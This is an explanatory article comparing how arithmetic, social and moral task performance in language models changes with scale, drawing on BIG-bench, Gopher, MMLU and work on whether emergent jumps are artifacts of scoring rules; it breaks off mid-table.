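# Sudden and gradual improvement with scale: arithmetic compared with social and moral tasks in language models

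## What a scaling curve is, and the claim about arithmetic and morality

A large language model is a neural network trained on a huge body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. At each point in a text, it gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. These models have grown very fast, from the 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) of OpenAI's GPT-2 to the 540 billion of Google's PaLM in 2022. Larger models do better on most tests. Performance on some tasks improves a little with each increase in size, while on others every small model fails and models past a certain size succeed. Researchers call an ability emergent when it appears suddenly like this. A common view holds that arithmetic and multi-step reasoning emerge, whereas social and moral judgment improves gradually.

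### How to read a scaling curve

Scale is the size of a model, measured either by its number of parameters or by the computation used to train it. Computation is counted in FLOPs, each of which is one elementary operation on numbers. Within one family of models, the two measures usually rise together. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists eight sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3, from 125 million parameters and about 2 × 10²⁰ FLOPs to 175 billion parameters and about 3 × 10²³ FLOPs. But DeepMind's Chinchilla, which has a quarter of the parameters of its earlier Gopher, took about the same computation to train because DeepMind used roughly four times as much text.

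A scaling curve plots a test score against scale. Each point is a separate, finished model, so the curve does not follow one model as it learns. The horizontal axis is nearly always logarithmic, so equal distances represent equal multiplications, and the step from 1 billion to 10 billion parameters takes up as much room as the step from 10 billion to 100 billion. On an ordinary axis, the seven smaller versions of GPT-3 would all fall in the first 8% of the plot. The logarithmic axis spreads them out, but it also makes large increases look smaller, such as the thirteenfold increase between the two largest versions.

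Most of the curves in this literature come from few-shot prompting, in which the tester puts a few solved examples before a question and the model continues the text without further training. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), which introduced DeepMind's Gopher, used five examples per question. One of its prompts shows five sentences, each labeled as describing a cause or a mere correlation, then a sixth sentence with the label left blank.

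Interpreting a score also requires knowing the chance level, the score that random guessing would get. It is 25% on a question with four options and close to zero when the model has to write out the answer to a sum. The tasks in the Gopher study offered between two and thirty-four options, so a score of 50% could be no better than guessing on a task with two options but well above chance on one with thirty-four.

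Curves fall into three broad shapes relative to that baseline. A smooth curve rises steadily with scale. An emergent curve stays near chance up to some scale and is well above chance beyond it. A flat curve stays near chance for every model tested. The Gopher researchers published scores for six model sizes, and three of their tasks roughly illustrate these shapes (the figures are percentages of correct answers).

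| Task | 44M | 117M | 417M | 1.4B | 7.1B | 280B | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent recognition: label what a request is for | 17.6 | 23.2 | 35.6 | 48.5 | 66.5 | 88.7 | smooth |
| Phrase relatedness: pick the phrase closest in meaning | 24.2 | 27.3 | 26.3 | 25.3 | 35.4 | 81.8 | emergent |
| Movie dialogue: same speaker or different? | 50.0 | 50.2 | 51.2 | 50.7 | 52.7 | 50.7 | flat |

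Accuracy on intent recognition improves with each increase in model size. Accuracy on phrase relatedness stays at about 25%, which is chance with four options, until it rises slightly at 7.1 billion parameters and reaches 82% in the largest model. That model is about forty times larger than the one before it, with none tested in between, so we can't tell from these results whether the improvement is sudden or steep but gradual. The label "flat" is also provisional, because it describes only the models tested. Wei's *137 emergent abilities of large language models* lists the movie-dialogue task among those the 540-billion-parameter PaLM could do.

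### Scoring rules

The vertical axis depends on a scoring rule. Exact match gives 1 if the whole output equals the target and 0 otherwise, so for 100 + 278 the answers 377 and 12 both score 0. The multiple-choice grade gives 1 if the correct option has the highest probability and 0 otherwise. The Gopher researchers added up the log-probabilities of the tokens in each option and took the option with the highest total as the model's choice.

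Two other rules are continuous metrics, which reflect even small changes in the model's probabilities. Cross-entropy, also called the loss, is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the correct answer. The Brier score is the squared difference between the model's probabilities and the correct answer, added up over the options. Lower is better for both.

Suppose a small model gives the right option out of four a probability of 0.05, gives one wrong option 0.40, and splits the rest evenly between the other two. A larger model raises the right option to 0.25 and leaves that wrong one at 0.40. Both models score 0 on the multiple-choice grade, but the cross-entropy falls from 3.0 to 1.4 and the Brier score from about 1.2 to about 0.8. Researchers dispute how many of the published jumps come from scoring rules that hide this kind of progress.

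### BIG-bench and the definition of emergence

Much of the evidence comes from BIG-bench (the Beyond the Imitation Game benchmark), a crowd-sourced collection of over 200 language-model tasks from 2022. Of the 137 emergent abilities that Wei collected, 67 are BIG-bench tasks. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, 450 researchers took part, and performance on most tasks improved smoothly with model size, while on others it stayed near zero for a while and then jumped. Contributors labeled their tasks with keywords such as "arithmetic" or "social reasoning", which let later analysts sort the curves by subject, though one task can have several keywords.

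Wei and colleagues give the usual definition of an emergent ability as one that larger models have and smaller models lack. That condition alone would fit gradual improvement from chance as well as a sudden jump, but the rest of their account narrows it in two ways. The improvement is sharp, with performance staying near random until a critical scale and then rising substantially above random, and it could not have been predicted by extending the trend of the smaller models. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, combine the two features by describing performance that stagnates and then improves "sharply and unpredictably".

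Sharpness and unpredictability are different properties, and a task could have one without the other. Sharpness is a property of the complete curve, while unpredictability depends on what an observer could have worked out when only the small models existed, and by what method. If an observer could have located the threshold from some other measurement on small models, the curve would be equally sharp but predictable.

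Below a threshold, it can be hard to tell whether more scale will help. The Word in Context test asks a model to identify the intended meaning of a word. Given one worked example, GPT-3 did no better than chance, even at 175 billion parameters. Its developers suspected that the network's design or training was the cause, and suggested building a model of comparable size with a different design. PaLM later scored above chance at 540 billion parameters, using about eight times GPT-3's training computation, without the major design change they had proposed.

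The threshold also depends on both the model family and the task. On a BIG-bench test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, GPT-3 began to beat chance at 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA at 68 billion. Wei and colleagues count 14 BIG-bench tasks on which a 62-billion-parameter PaLM beat chance but larger LaMDA and GPT-3 models did not. They suggest better training data and differences in architecture as possible reasons, but did not isolate the effect of either.

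*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), notes that many people also use "emergent" more loosely, for anything a model picks up from next-token prediction without specific training for it. Under this definition, arithmetic and moral judgment would both qualify, whatever the shape of their scaling curves. The claim about the two domains is meaningful only under the narrower definition.

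### Who makes the claim

The claim is that arithmetic and multi-step reasoning have emergent curves while social and moral tasks have smooth ones. No published source seems to make both parts of this claim together, and the part about arithmetic is much better documented. In *Characterizing Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models*, a blog post for general readers, Wei and Tay (2022) report that GPT-3's performance on multi-digit addition stays flat from 100 million to 13 billion parameters and then jumps substantially. They add that no model family improved smoothly on the three tasks they plot, including multi-step arithmetic. Quanta Magazine similarly describes GPT-3's ability to add as changing "as if with the flip of a switch".

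The idea still appears in the introduction to *The Geometry of Thought* (2026), which states that larger scale enables arithmetic, symbolic manipulation and multi-hop inference (reasoning that chains several facts together), and that smaller models cannot do these under any prompting strategy. This claim holds better for prompting than for learning in general. Wei and colleagues report that in a LaMDA experiment, extra training on written-out intermediate steps began to help with eight-digit addition at only 40 million parameters.

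The closest published statement of both halves of the claim is in *Harnessing the Power of LLMs in Practice* (2023), a survey for people who use language models. It says that GPT-3's ability to do two-digit addition "only becomes apparent when the number of parameters exceeds 13B", and one paragraph later that commonsense reasoning "increases gradually with the growth of model size". This is weak support for a claim about morality. The second passage is about common sense, and the datasets it mentions are StrategyQA, whose questions take several steps of inference, and a set of school science questions. Wei and colleagues class StrategyQA as emergent. The same part of the survey also says that scale gradually improves reasoning abilities in general, including arithmetic.

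The full claim reads like a summary of BIG-bench, which contains tasks of both kinds, and it may well have begun as a loose recollection of those results. But the 2021 Gopher study, the first to sort BIG-bench scores by subject, found a different pattern. Across 62 of the multiple-choice tasks, scale made little difference in arithmetic, algebra and mathematics. The largest gains came in the categories called Alignment and Social Bias, which the team took as a sign that Gopher was beginning to grasp implicit human preferences. Some of these categories are tiny (arithmetic had two tasks), so the contrast is weak evidence.

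Wei and colleagues analyzed a far larger share of BIG-bench and found, to their surprise, that arithmetic had a relatively low percentage of emergent tasks. Social reasoning had one of the highest. Both domains include emergent tasks and tasks that improve smoothly. The emergent list includes modified arithmetic and Social IQa, a test about everyday social situations, while the smooth list includes simple arithmetic and simple ethical questions. All these results describe models from 2020 to 2022, not current systems.

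### Why the difference would matter

Whether human values are hard for a machine to learn matters to people who think about AI safety. Beren Millidge, in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024), calls values "relatively computationally simple" and argues that models learn them with very little difficulty because people write about them so much. Matthew Barnett's post *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* addresses a related debate over whether researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who have long warned that AI will be hard to align with human aims, should change their minds now that GPT-4 follows directions and keeps within moral limits fairly well.

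Millidge relies on evidence other than scaling curves, such as the small size of the models that judge outputs during training and the general rule that judging a result is easier than producing it. But the claim about curves, if true, would seem to support his side too. If moral judgment improved steadily from the smallest models upward while addition improved only once models had billions of parameters, one could infer that values are easier to learn than technical skill. A developer might then expect a system to understand what people care about well before it became capable enough to be dangerous. The inference requires both that the claim about the curves is true and that a gradual curve marks an easy concept and a sudden one a hard concept.

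## Published curves for arithmetic, social and moral tasks

In 2022, Wei and colleagues published the broadest attempt to sort scaling curves by shape. They collected scores for GPT-3, LaMDA, Gopher, Chinchilla and PaLM, looked for tasks on which small models scored at chance and large ones scored above it, and then went through BIG-bench task by task. Some of the clearest jumps were in arithmetic, but other arithmetic tasks improved smoothly or stayed flat, and the results on social and moral tasks were just as mixed.

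### The arithmetic jumps

OpenAI tested GPT-3 on addition and subtraction with numbers of a fixed length, and the model size at which it began to succeed depended on that length. Wei and colleagues place the first above-chance scores at 13 billion parameters (2.3 × 10²² FLOPs) for three-digit problems and at 175 billion (3.1 × 10²³ FLOPs) for four- and five-digit problems. Wei and Tay describe performance on multi-digit addition as flat up to 13 billion parameters, and count the 13-billion model as a failure. Both descriptions can be right, since a model may manage three digits and still fail at five.

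We can locate some of these jumps more precisely than others. OpenAI trained GPT-3 models with 6.7 billion and 13 billion parameters, so the three-digit jump happened within a doubling of model size. It trained none between 13 billion and 175 billion, so the four- and five-digit scores may have climbed gradually across that interval. LaMDA has the finest resolution, with thirteen sizes from 2.1 million to 137 billion parameters. On BIG-bench's modified arithmetic task, its scores stayed near zero through several orders of magnitude of training computation, then rose between the 29-billion and 68-billion models, though its cross-entropy was already improving at smaller sizes.

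A jump is easy to see on arithmetic tests that ask for a written answer, because a guesser almost never produces a correct three-digit sum. A model that gets one sum in ten right is already far above chance. On a yes-or-no test about people's behavior, a ten-point gain over chance would be hard to tell from luck unless the test had about a hundred questions or more. Many of the arithmetic tests ask for a written answer and many of the social and moral tests offer a few fixed options, so comparing the domains partly means comparing formats.

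Wei and colleagues say that some arithmetic results in the same paper are not necessarily emergent, because the curves are smooth and predictable. In these results, PaLM set records on three arithmetic reasoning benchmarks with 540 billion parameters and only a few worked examples in the prompt, beating models trained for those tasks.

### Written-out reasoning

The other half of the popular claim about technical skill concerns multi-step reasoning, where the main evidence comes from chain-of-thought prompting. Ordinary few-shot prompting gives the model example questions with only their answers, while chain-of-thought prompting also includes the steps. For a shop that buys three boxes of twelve pens and sends back five pens, the example would show that 3 × 12 = 36 and 36 − 5 = 31 before giving the answer, 31. The model imitates this format and writes its own steps for the new question.

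Wei and colleagues call a method emergent if it brings no benefit, or does harm, until the model reaches a certain size. With LaMDA, chain-of-thought prompting overtook ordinary prompting on math word problems only at about 10²³ FLOPs, or roughly 100 billion parameters, though their summary table lists the 68-billion-parameter model. With PaLM, it began to help on the multi-step questions of StrategyQA at 62 billion parameters. A version that adds "Let's think step-by-step" and uses no worked examples began to help at 175 billion parameters, with GPT-3. Wei and Tay report that a model trained with about 10²⁴ FLOPs solved 57% of GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, using chain-of-thought prompting.

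Unlike the arithmetic curves, these show the gap between two ways of prompting the same model. That gap can open suddenly even if the score under ordinary prompting rises slowly. The model size at which writing out steps starts to help also depends on how the model learns to do it. In LaMDA, extra training on writing out steps helped with eight-digit addition at a size about 1,700 times smaller than chain-of-thought prompting needed to help with word problems.

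Wei and colleagues offer one intuition about why size might matter. If a problem takes a certain number of sequential computations, a model that answers immediately may need at least about that many layers, because each layer can build only on the results of the layers below it. But they consider the existing explanations weak, and the BIG-bench results without chain-of-thought prompting don't fit the idea that multi-step reasoning simply appears once a model is large enough. The keyword "multi-step" was among those with a large share of flat tasks, so even the 540-billion-parameter PaLM was still guessing on many of them.

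### Sorting BIG-bench by hand

Two authors together classified the curves for all 210 BIG-bench tasks. They used their own definition of emergence but set no numerical cutoff for "near random", arguing that any rule they chose would involve the same subjective judgments. They published the full lists so that readers could check them. The lists contain 67 emergent tasks, 58 smooth ones and 45 flat ones. Of the 40 tasks that fit none of these groups, there were 27 on which models beat chance but larger models did no better than smaller ones, and five on which larger models did worse.

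The table lists four tasks from each domain. For emergent tasks, it also gives the first model that scored above chance, according to Wei and colleagues or Wei's later list.

| Domain | Task | What the model has to do | Shape of the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | simple arithmetic | solve short, easy sums | smooth |
| Arithmetic | arithmetic | add, subtract, multiply and divide numbers of up to five digits | emergent (1B) |
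| Arithmetic | modified arithmetic | do three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, sometimes with a small change to the usual rule | emergent (GPT-3, 13B) |
| Arithmetic | multistep arithmetic | work out a long expression with nested brackets | flat |
| Social | intent recognition | label what a request is for | smooth |
| Social | Social IQa | choose the likeliest motive, reaction or next step in an everyday situation | emergent (GPT-3, 175B) |
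| Social | strange stories | explain why a character in a short story spoke or acted as they did | emergent (GPT-3, 175B) |
| Social | social support | tell supportive remarks from unsupportive ones | above chance, unrelated to scale |
| Moral | simple ethical questions | choose the acceptable course of action | smooth |
| Moral | causal judgment | predict whether most people would say that someone caused, or intended, an outcome | emergent (PaLM, 540B) |
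| Moral | moral permissibility | decide whether an action in a dilemma is permissible | above chance, unrelated to scale |
| Moral | HHH alignment | pick the more helpful, honest and harmless of two replies | flat |

The arithmetic curves roughly follow the difficulty of the problems. Models improve smoothly on easy problems and need billions of parameters for longer or more unusual ones, and every model failed on nested expressions. GPT-3 needed 175 billion parameters to beat chance on the social tasks Social IQa and strange stories, more than thirteen times as many as it needed for three-digit addition, so these tasks do not support the idea that understanding people comes early. Causal judgment, which tests the everyday judgments behind praise and blame, required an even larger model.

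An emergent label often depends on a single data point. According to the list by Wei, 25 of the 67 emergent tasks first rose above chance with the 540-billion-parameter PaLM, 15 with the 175-billion GPT-3 and 8 with the 137-billion LaMDA. Each is the largest model in its family, so for these 48 tasks the whole jump is the last point on the curve. PaLM came in only three sizes (8, 62 and 540 billion), which leaves nearly a ninefold gap before the final point. The score on causal judgment, one of the PaLM tasks, may have jumped, or it may have begun a steady climb somewhere after 62 billion parameters.

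The labels are also less certain than the lists suggest. The two authors say they agreed with confidence on every task they called emergent, but they worked together, so two people sorting separately might have produced different lists. Another measurement of the same benchmark conflicts with at least one label. Berti and colleagues describe "breakthroughness", a score the creators of BIG-bench used to identify tasks where performance jumped unpredictably at a certain scale. Modified arithmetic and figure-of-speech detection scored high, which matches the hand-sorted lists. However, a task on identifying chemical elements also scored high, and Wei and colleagues had labeled it smooth.

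BIG-bench includes two short versions of BBQ, a benchmark for social bias in question answering. One is on the smooth list, and the other is among the five tasks on which larger models did worse. The results may differ because the versions contain different kinds of questions, since Wei and colleagues note elsewhere that bias on BBQ can grow with scale when the context is ambiguous.

### Comparing subjects by keyword

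Wei and colleagues combined the hand-sorted lists with the contributors' keywords to see which subjects had the highest share of emergent tasks. They considered only keywords with at least five tasks and compared percentages, because raw counts would mostly reflect how popular each keyword was. The five keywords with the highest shares were analogical reasoning, word sense disambiguation, truthfulness, social reasoning and emotional understanding. Arithmetic and mathematics had low shares, although arithmetic had produced some of the earliest examples of emergence. Logical and causal reasoning did not stand out either. They concluded that there was no clear trend in which types of task emerge.

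This contradicts the popular claim that arithmetic emerges while social skills grow gradually. It is weak evidence for the reverse, though, because the low share for arithmetic owes a lot to how the analysts counted. BIG-bench has eight tasks with "arithmetic" in the name. Five are versions of simple arithmetic that differ mainly in how they present or score the questions, and all five are on the smooth list. The task called "arithmetic", with sums of up to five digits, is missing from the keyword analysis. The analysts filed it under "other" because it emerged at 1 billion parameters and they had groups only for tasks that emerged with the larger GPT-3, LaMDA and PaLM models.

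Judging by names alone, one of the seven arithmetic tasks in the analysis (14%) is emergent. If we count the five versions of simple arithmetic as one task and put the missing task back among the emergent ones, the share rises to two out of four (50%). The keyword covers more than these eight tasks, so the effect on the published percentage would be smaller, but a few decisions can easily change a share calculated from so few items.

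The social keywords have a different problem, because they cover much more than social life. *Scaling Language Models* lists the keywords for the 62 BIG-bench tasks that DeepMind used. Thirteen come under social reasoning, including detecting figures of speech, evaluating logical arguments, and answering reading questions from the GRE, the American exam for graduate school. Twelve of the thirteen also appear in the lists by Wei and colleagues, who class seven as emergent, two as smooth, one as flat and two as unrelated to scale. The seven emergent tasks include all three examples above.

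The same three tasks also count toward emotional understanding, so the same curves partly explain the high shares of two of the five leading keywords. Reading comprehension accounts for part of the high ranking of "social reasoning", a keyword that would probably make readers think of questions about friendship or motive, such as those in Social IQa.

Some of the tests behind these labels are very small. Wei and colleagues warn that the logical arguments task has only 32 questions, so a model with a true accuracy of 50% could easily score from 33% to 67%. On the GRE questions, the 7.1-billion-parameter Gopher model scored 50% and the 280-billion-parameter model scored 27%. The scores of all six model sizes are consistent with a test of only 22 questions, which would make the drop a difference of five answers. Wei and colleagues list the GRE task as emergent with the 62-billion-parameter PaLM,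 but the Gopher figures suggest that a single curve on such a small test deserves little trust.

### Where scale helped Gopher

DeepMind trained all six sizes of its Gopher models on the same dataset for the same number of tokens, so the differences between them come from size and the computation that goes with it. This makes them easier to compare than models from different companies. *Scaling Language Models* compares the 280-billion-parameter model with the best smaller one on 152 tasks. The largest model improved by more than 25% on 79 tasks, improved by up to 25% on 57, and did the same or worse on 16. These are relative gains, so a rise from 20% to 30% counts as a 50% improvement.

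Scale helped most in medicine, science, technology, the social sciences and the humanities. The largest gain was in figure-of-speech detection, where accuracy rose from 13% to 53%. Scale helped least in mathematics, logical reasoning and common sense. The researchers attributed the small gains in common sense to the strength of the smaller models, which left less room for improvement. The smaller models were not similarly strong in mathematics, and the researchers concluded that scale alone was unlikely to bring a breakthrough on certain kinds of mathematical and logical problems.

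For BIG-bench, this contrast between social and mathematical tasks rests on very little evidence. The two categories that gained most, Alignment and Social Bias, both consist of the same single task, the alignment questionnaire, on which accuracy rose from 43% at 7.1 billion parameters to 79% at 280 billion. The arithmetic category consists of two puzzles rather than plain sums. One asks whether a series of walking directions leads back to the starting point, and the other asks which pieces of information are needed to answer a question.

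Several of the tasks DeepMind tested also appear in the hand-sorted lists, so we can compare the labels with independent scores. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Task | Label from Wei and colleagues | 44M | 1.4B | 7.1B | 280B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigate (walking directions) | flat | 50.4 | 51.4 | 48.5 | 51.1 |
| Evaluating information essentiality | smooth | 15.2 | 15.2 | 15.2 | 16.7 |
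| StrategyQA | emergent | 46.0 | 52.2 | 56.8 | 61.0 |
| Figure-of-speech detection | emergent | 5.5 | 9.1 | 12.7 | 52.7 |
| Dark humor detection | unrelated to scale | 55.8 | 48.1 | 59.7 | 83.1 |
| Causal judgment | emergent | 51.3 | 51.3 | 54.0 | 50.8 |
| Moral permissibility | unrelated to scale | 46.9 | 52.2 | 52.8 | 55.1 |

Gopher's results on navigate and figure-of-speech detection match the tasks' labels. Causal judgment is also consistent with its label, because Gopher never reached the 540 billion parameters at which PaLM first beat chance. Gopher's results clearly differ from the labels on three other tasks. Its accuracy on StrategyQA rises smoothly, by a few points at almost every size, although the task is on the emergent list. Performance on dark humor detection jumps in the largest Gopher model, although the task is labeled as unaffected by scale. Performance on the information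 puzzle stays flat despite a smooth label.

The results for moral permissibility are harder to interpret. Accuracy rises by eight points between the smallest and the largest model, but the final score of 55% is still close to the 50% expected from guessing on a yes-or-no question. If the curve is smooth, it shows very little learning. Judgments about whether an action is permissible also can't be checked the way a sum can, so some of the missing accuracy may reflect disagreement among the people whose answers set the standard.

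Differences in training text and prompts probably each explain some of the disagreement between the two sources. DeepMind put five worked examples before each question, while Wei and colleagues plot BIG-bench results with two. A published label describes how particular models performed on a task with a particular prompt, and the curve for the same task can have a different shape in another model family.

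DeepMind tested another social judgment by asking its models to pick out toxic comments from an online collection. A toxic comment is a rude or disrespectful one that is likely to drive someone out of a discussion. The score is AUC, the probability that a model rates a random toxic comment as more toxic than a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. The smaller models scored around 0.5 or lower, and the largest reached about 0.76 when shown twenty examples. Wei and colleagues list this as an emergent ability that first appears in the 7.1-billion-parameter Gopher model.

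### Exam questions in MMLU

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) consists of multiple-choice exams on 57 subjects, with four options per question. It avoids the problem of overlapping keywords because each subject belongs to exactly one of four groups: the humanities, the social sciences, STEM (science, technology, engineering and mathematics) and everything else. In Wei and colleagues' comparison, the 7-billion-parameter versions of Gopher and Chinchilla scored near the 25% chance level in all four groups. The largest versions gained most in the humanities and social sciences and least in STEM. The curves for the four groups had similar shapes but rose by different amounts.

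Two of the subjects are explicitly moral. Moral Disputes covers debates in applied ethics. Each question in Moral Scenarios describes two short situations, and the model must choose whether the narrator does something clearly wrong in the first, the second, both or neither. The table gives Gopher's accuracy, in percent, on these and some mathematics subjects, from *Scaling Language Models*.

| Subject | 7.1B | 280B |
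|---|---|---|
| Moral Disputes | 28.9 | 66.8 |
| Moral Scenarios | 24.1 | 40.2 |
| High School Psychology | 31.4 | 81.8 |
| Elementary Mathematics | 26.2 | 33.6 |
| High School Mathematics | 23.0 | 23.7 |
| College Mathematics | 25.0 | 37.0 |
| All 57 subjects | 29.5 | 60.0 |

This table alone would suggest that moral knowledge appears abruptly and mathematics barely appears at all. Similarly, Wei's list includes 51 of the 57 subjects as emergent in Chinchilla, among them Moral Disputes, Moral Scenarios and Business Ethics. Three of the other six are Abstract Algebra, College Mathematics and High School Mathematics.

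There are two reasons to be cautious about this result. Neither family has a model between 7 billion parameters and its largest version, a tenfold gap for Chinchilla and a fortyfold one for Gopher, so steady improvement would look the same as a jump. The exams also reward knowledge, and a student can answer many applied ethics questions by remembering who argued what, without judging a case. In a comparison with other companies' models, *Scaling Language Models* reports generally larger and more consistent gains on tests that depend on knowledge than on tests that depend on reasoning.

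Moral Scenarios comes closer to testing judgment, and the gain there was much smaller. The largest Gopher model scored 40%. Each question requires two judgments, so a model would get that score if it judged each situation correctly 63% of the time, independently of the other. By that estimate, Gopher went from guessing to being right somewhat more often than not about cases that the test's designers considered clear.

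### Arithmetic in models from 2026

All the curves so far come from models released by 2022, and scores on some tests from that period have since risen sharply. Ni (2026), in *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, reports that leading models now score above 95% on GSM8K, where 57% was a notable result four years earlier. But Ni argues that success on word problems hides weaknesses in basic number skills, and tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 on several benchmarks to find them. All three models now have successors.

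The most informative test is Number Cookbook, which covers elementary operations such as adding, comparing, converting between formats and picking out digits, for whole numbers, decimals, fractions and scientific notation. Ni split the questions by length into an ordinary range and a longer one. Ni reports exact match as well as digit match, which gives credit for correct digits. Ni ran Gemini 3 twice, first with internal reasoning set to its minimum and then to "high". The table gives the scores in percent.

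| Score | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3, minimal reasoning | Gemini 3, high reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match, ordinary lengths | 76.6 | 82.2 | 92.5 | 86.4 |
| Exact match, longer numbers | 40.2 | 50.0 | 63.4 | 85.0 |
| Digit match, ordinary lengths | 89.5 | 88.2 | – | – |
| Digit match, longer numbers | 65.2 | 62.0 | – | – |

Exact-match accuracy falls by about 30 points or more on longer numbers in three of the four columns. GPT-3 had a similar weakness in 2020, when four- and five-digit sums required a much larger model than three-digit ones, though the numbers that cause trouble are now much longer. Ni attributes the drop to models learning a procedure for numbers of the lengths they saw in training and failing to extend it to longer ones.

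Extra reasoning nearly removes Gemini 3's drop in accuracy on longer numbers. With the high setting, the model used an average of 6,247 tokens per question instead of 293, about 21 times as many, and did slightly worse on numbers of ordinary length. Most of the benefit came on tasks that involve carrying out procedures, such as adding or extracting digits, where accuracy on longer numbers rose by 29 percentage points. It rose by 9 points on tasks that depend on reading a number correctly, such as comparing two decimals. Writing out the steps still helps with arithmetic, as the 2022 work on chain-of-thought prompting found, but users can now choose how much of this a model does. Two scores for the same model can therefore differ by more than 20 points with no change in its size.

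A model's score on one benchmark is also weak evidence of its general arithmetic ability. GPT-5.4 had the lowest exact-match scores on Number Cookbook but the highest on two other benchmarks that Ni used. One of these was GSM-Symbolic, which replaces the numbers in grade-school word problems with new ones. GPT-5.4 solved 97% of the main GSM-Symbolic set, while Gemini 3 with minimal reasoning solved only 26%. The 26% looks oddly low for a leading model, and may reflect how Ni prompted Gemini 3 or read its answers more than its ability to calculate.

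Ni gives no parameter counts or training computation, so these results cannot show the shape of a curve or extend any of the plots from 2022. Ni says that scale improves some number skills and leaves others fragile, but the experiments compare different companies' models and levels of reasoning, not different sizes within a family.

Ni's results bear on another explanation for late jumps in arithmetic, the way models split numbers into tokens. The usual method merges characters that often occur together in the training text. As Ni explains, 12345 might become a single token while 12346 becomes 123 and 46, so the model receives neighboring numbers in unrelated forms and has trouble learning what each position means. Ni found that the three model families failed at different number tasks. For instance, Claude Opus 4.6 accurately compared much longer decimals than the other two could, while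 Gemini 3 was best at counting digits. Ni takes this as a sign that differences in tokens matter.

*Scaling Language Models* suggested in 2021 that poor tokens for numbers might explain Gopher's weak results on a mathematics dataset. In 2022, Wei and colleagues suggested that PaLM's splitting of numbers into separate digits might be one reason its 62-billion-parameter version succeeded on tasks that larger models failed. If these explanations are right, the arithmetic curves partly reflect an awkward way of splitting numbers into tokens, which a larger model can overcome and a different design can avoid. But these sources compare models that differ in many other ways, so we can't say how far better tokens would have moved any of the thresholds.

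## How a scoring rule can make steady progress look sudden

Arithmetic tests usually give no credit for an answer that is almost right. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that a rule like this can make steady improvement look like a sudden jump. In their supporting calculation, the chance of getting each token right rises smoothly with model size, while the test score stays near zero and then climbs. The calculation also applies to moral tests that score several judgments together.

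### From the loss to the test score

Larger language models predict text better, and researchers have often found that the loss follows a power law: multiplying the number of parameters by a given factor always divides the loss by the same amount. Schaeffer and colleagues suppose that the loss on each token of a test answer behaves this way too. For a model with N parameters,

loss = (c/N)ᵃ

where c and a are positive constants. Undoing the logarithm in the loss gives p, the probability of the correct token:

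p = exp(−loss)

As N grows, the loss shrinks toward 0 and p rises smoothly toward 1. Now suppose that the correct answer is L tokens long and that the test uses exact match. If the model has the same chance p on every token, and a mistake on one token has no effect on the others, the chance of getting all L right is p multiplied by itself L times:

exact match ≈ pᴸ

Token edit distance counts the tokens that someone would have to add, delete or change to turn the output into the target. Leaving aside additions and deletions, each token is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected count is

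token edit distance ≈ L × (1 − p)

The table shows this calculation for a five-token answer. Its first column gives each model's size relative to the smallest, assuming for illustration that a = ½, so that a model four times as large has half the loss.

| Relative size | Loss per token | p | Exact match | Expected edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 4 | 0.36 | 0.70 | 17% | 1.5 |
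| 43 | 0.11 | 0.90 | 59% | 0.5 |
| 518 | 0.03 | 0.97 | 86% | 0.15 |

Raising p from 0.5 to 0.7 removes one wrong token from the average answer, and so does raising it from 0.7 to 0.9, but the first step adds 14 points to the exact-match score and the second adds 42. For models smaller than the one in the top row, the exact-match score is almost zero. A model about a fifth of that size has p = 0.2 and scores 0.03%, although it gets one token in five right.

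Under this power law, a longer answer delays the rise in exact match but doesn't make it more sudden. Multiplying the loss by five moves the whole curve to the right by a factor of 25 in model size, so on a logarithmic axis the five-token curve has the same shape as the one-token curve. For either, a rise from 10% to 90% takes a model about 480 times larger. Edit distance looks smooth in the table because p is already rising at sizes where p⁵ is still close to zero. If we added much smaller models, edit distance would start with a flat stretch too.

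With a = ½ in the formula, doubling a model's size can never add more than about 13 points to its exact-match score, however long the answer is. A much larger gain from one doubling would require the loss on that task to fall faster than in this example. Schaeffer and colleagues use the power law as an illustration, and their argument depends only on p rising smoothly. For a five-token answer, exact match climbs faster than p wherever p is above about 0.67, whatever the shape of the curve for p.

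### Thresholds, small tests and missing sizes

A model answers a multiple-choice question with a single choice, so errors can't compound across tokens. Schaeffer and colleagues attribute sudden gains on such questions to a threshold, since the grade stays at 0 until the model gives the right option a higher probability than any other.

Suppose half of the correct answers on a yes-or-no test are yes. A small model knows nothing about the subject and gives yes a probability of 0.60 on every question, so it always answers yes and scores 50%. A larger model has the same lean but gives the right answer 0.05 more probability than the small model did, so the right answer gets 0.65 when it is yes and 0.45 when it is no. This model still always answers yes and scores 50%. A third model gives the right answer 0.11 more than the small model did, so the right answer gets 0.71 or 0.51. Both are above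 0.50, so the third model scores 100%. The three models' Brier scores, where lower is better, improve steadily from 0.52 to 0.43 to 0.32.

Real questions differ in difficulty, so they would cross the threshold at different model sizes, and the score on the whole test would rise gradually. A threshold makes progress on a whole test look abrupt only when many questions cross it at about the same size, as in this example, where the same lean affects every question. A continuous metric doesn't always remove the jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports a turning point on MMLU in accuracy and also in two continuous metrics, the Brier score and the probability of the correct answer.

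Progress can also look sudden when a test has too few questions to distinguish a low score from zero. Schaeffer and colleagues compare this to estimating a coin's chance of landing heads. After one flip the estimate can only be 0 or 1, after two it can be 0, 0.5 or 1, and after F flips it can change only in steps of 1/F. A test with 100 questions therefore can't show a score between 0 and 1%. The table applies this to small models and five-token answers.

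| p | True exact-match score | Chance of scoring zero on 100 questions | Expected correct answers out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
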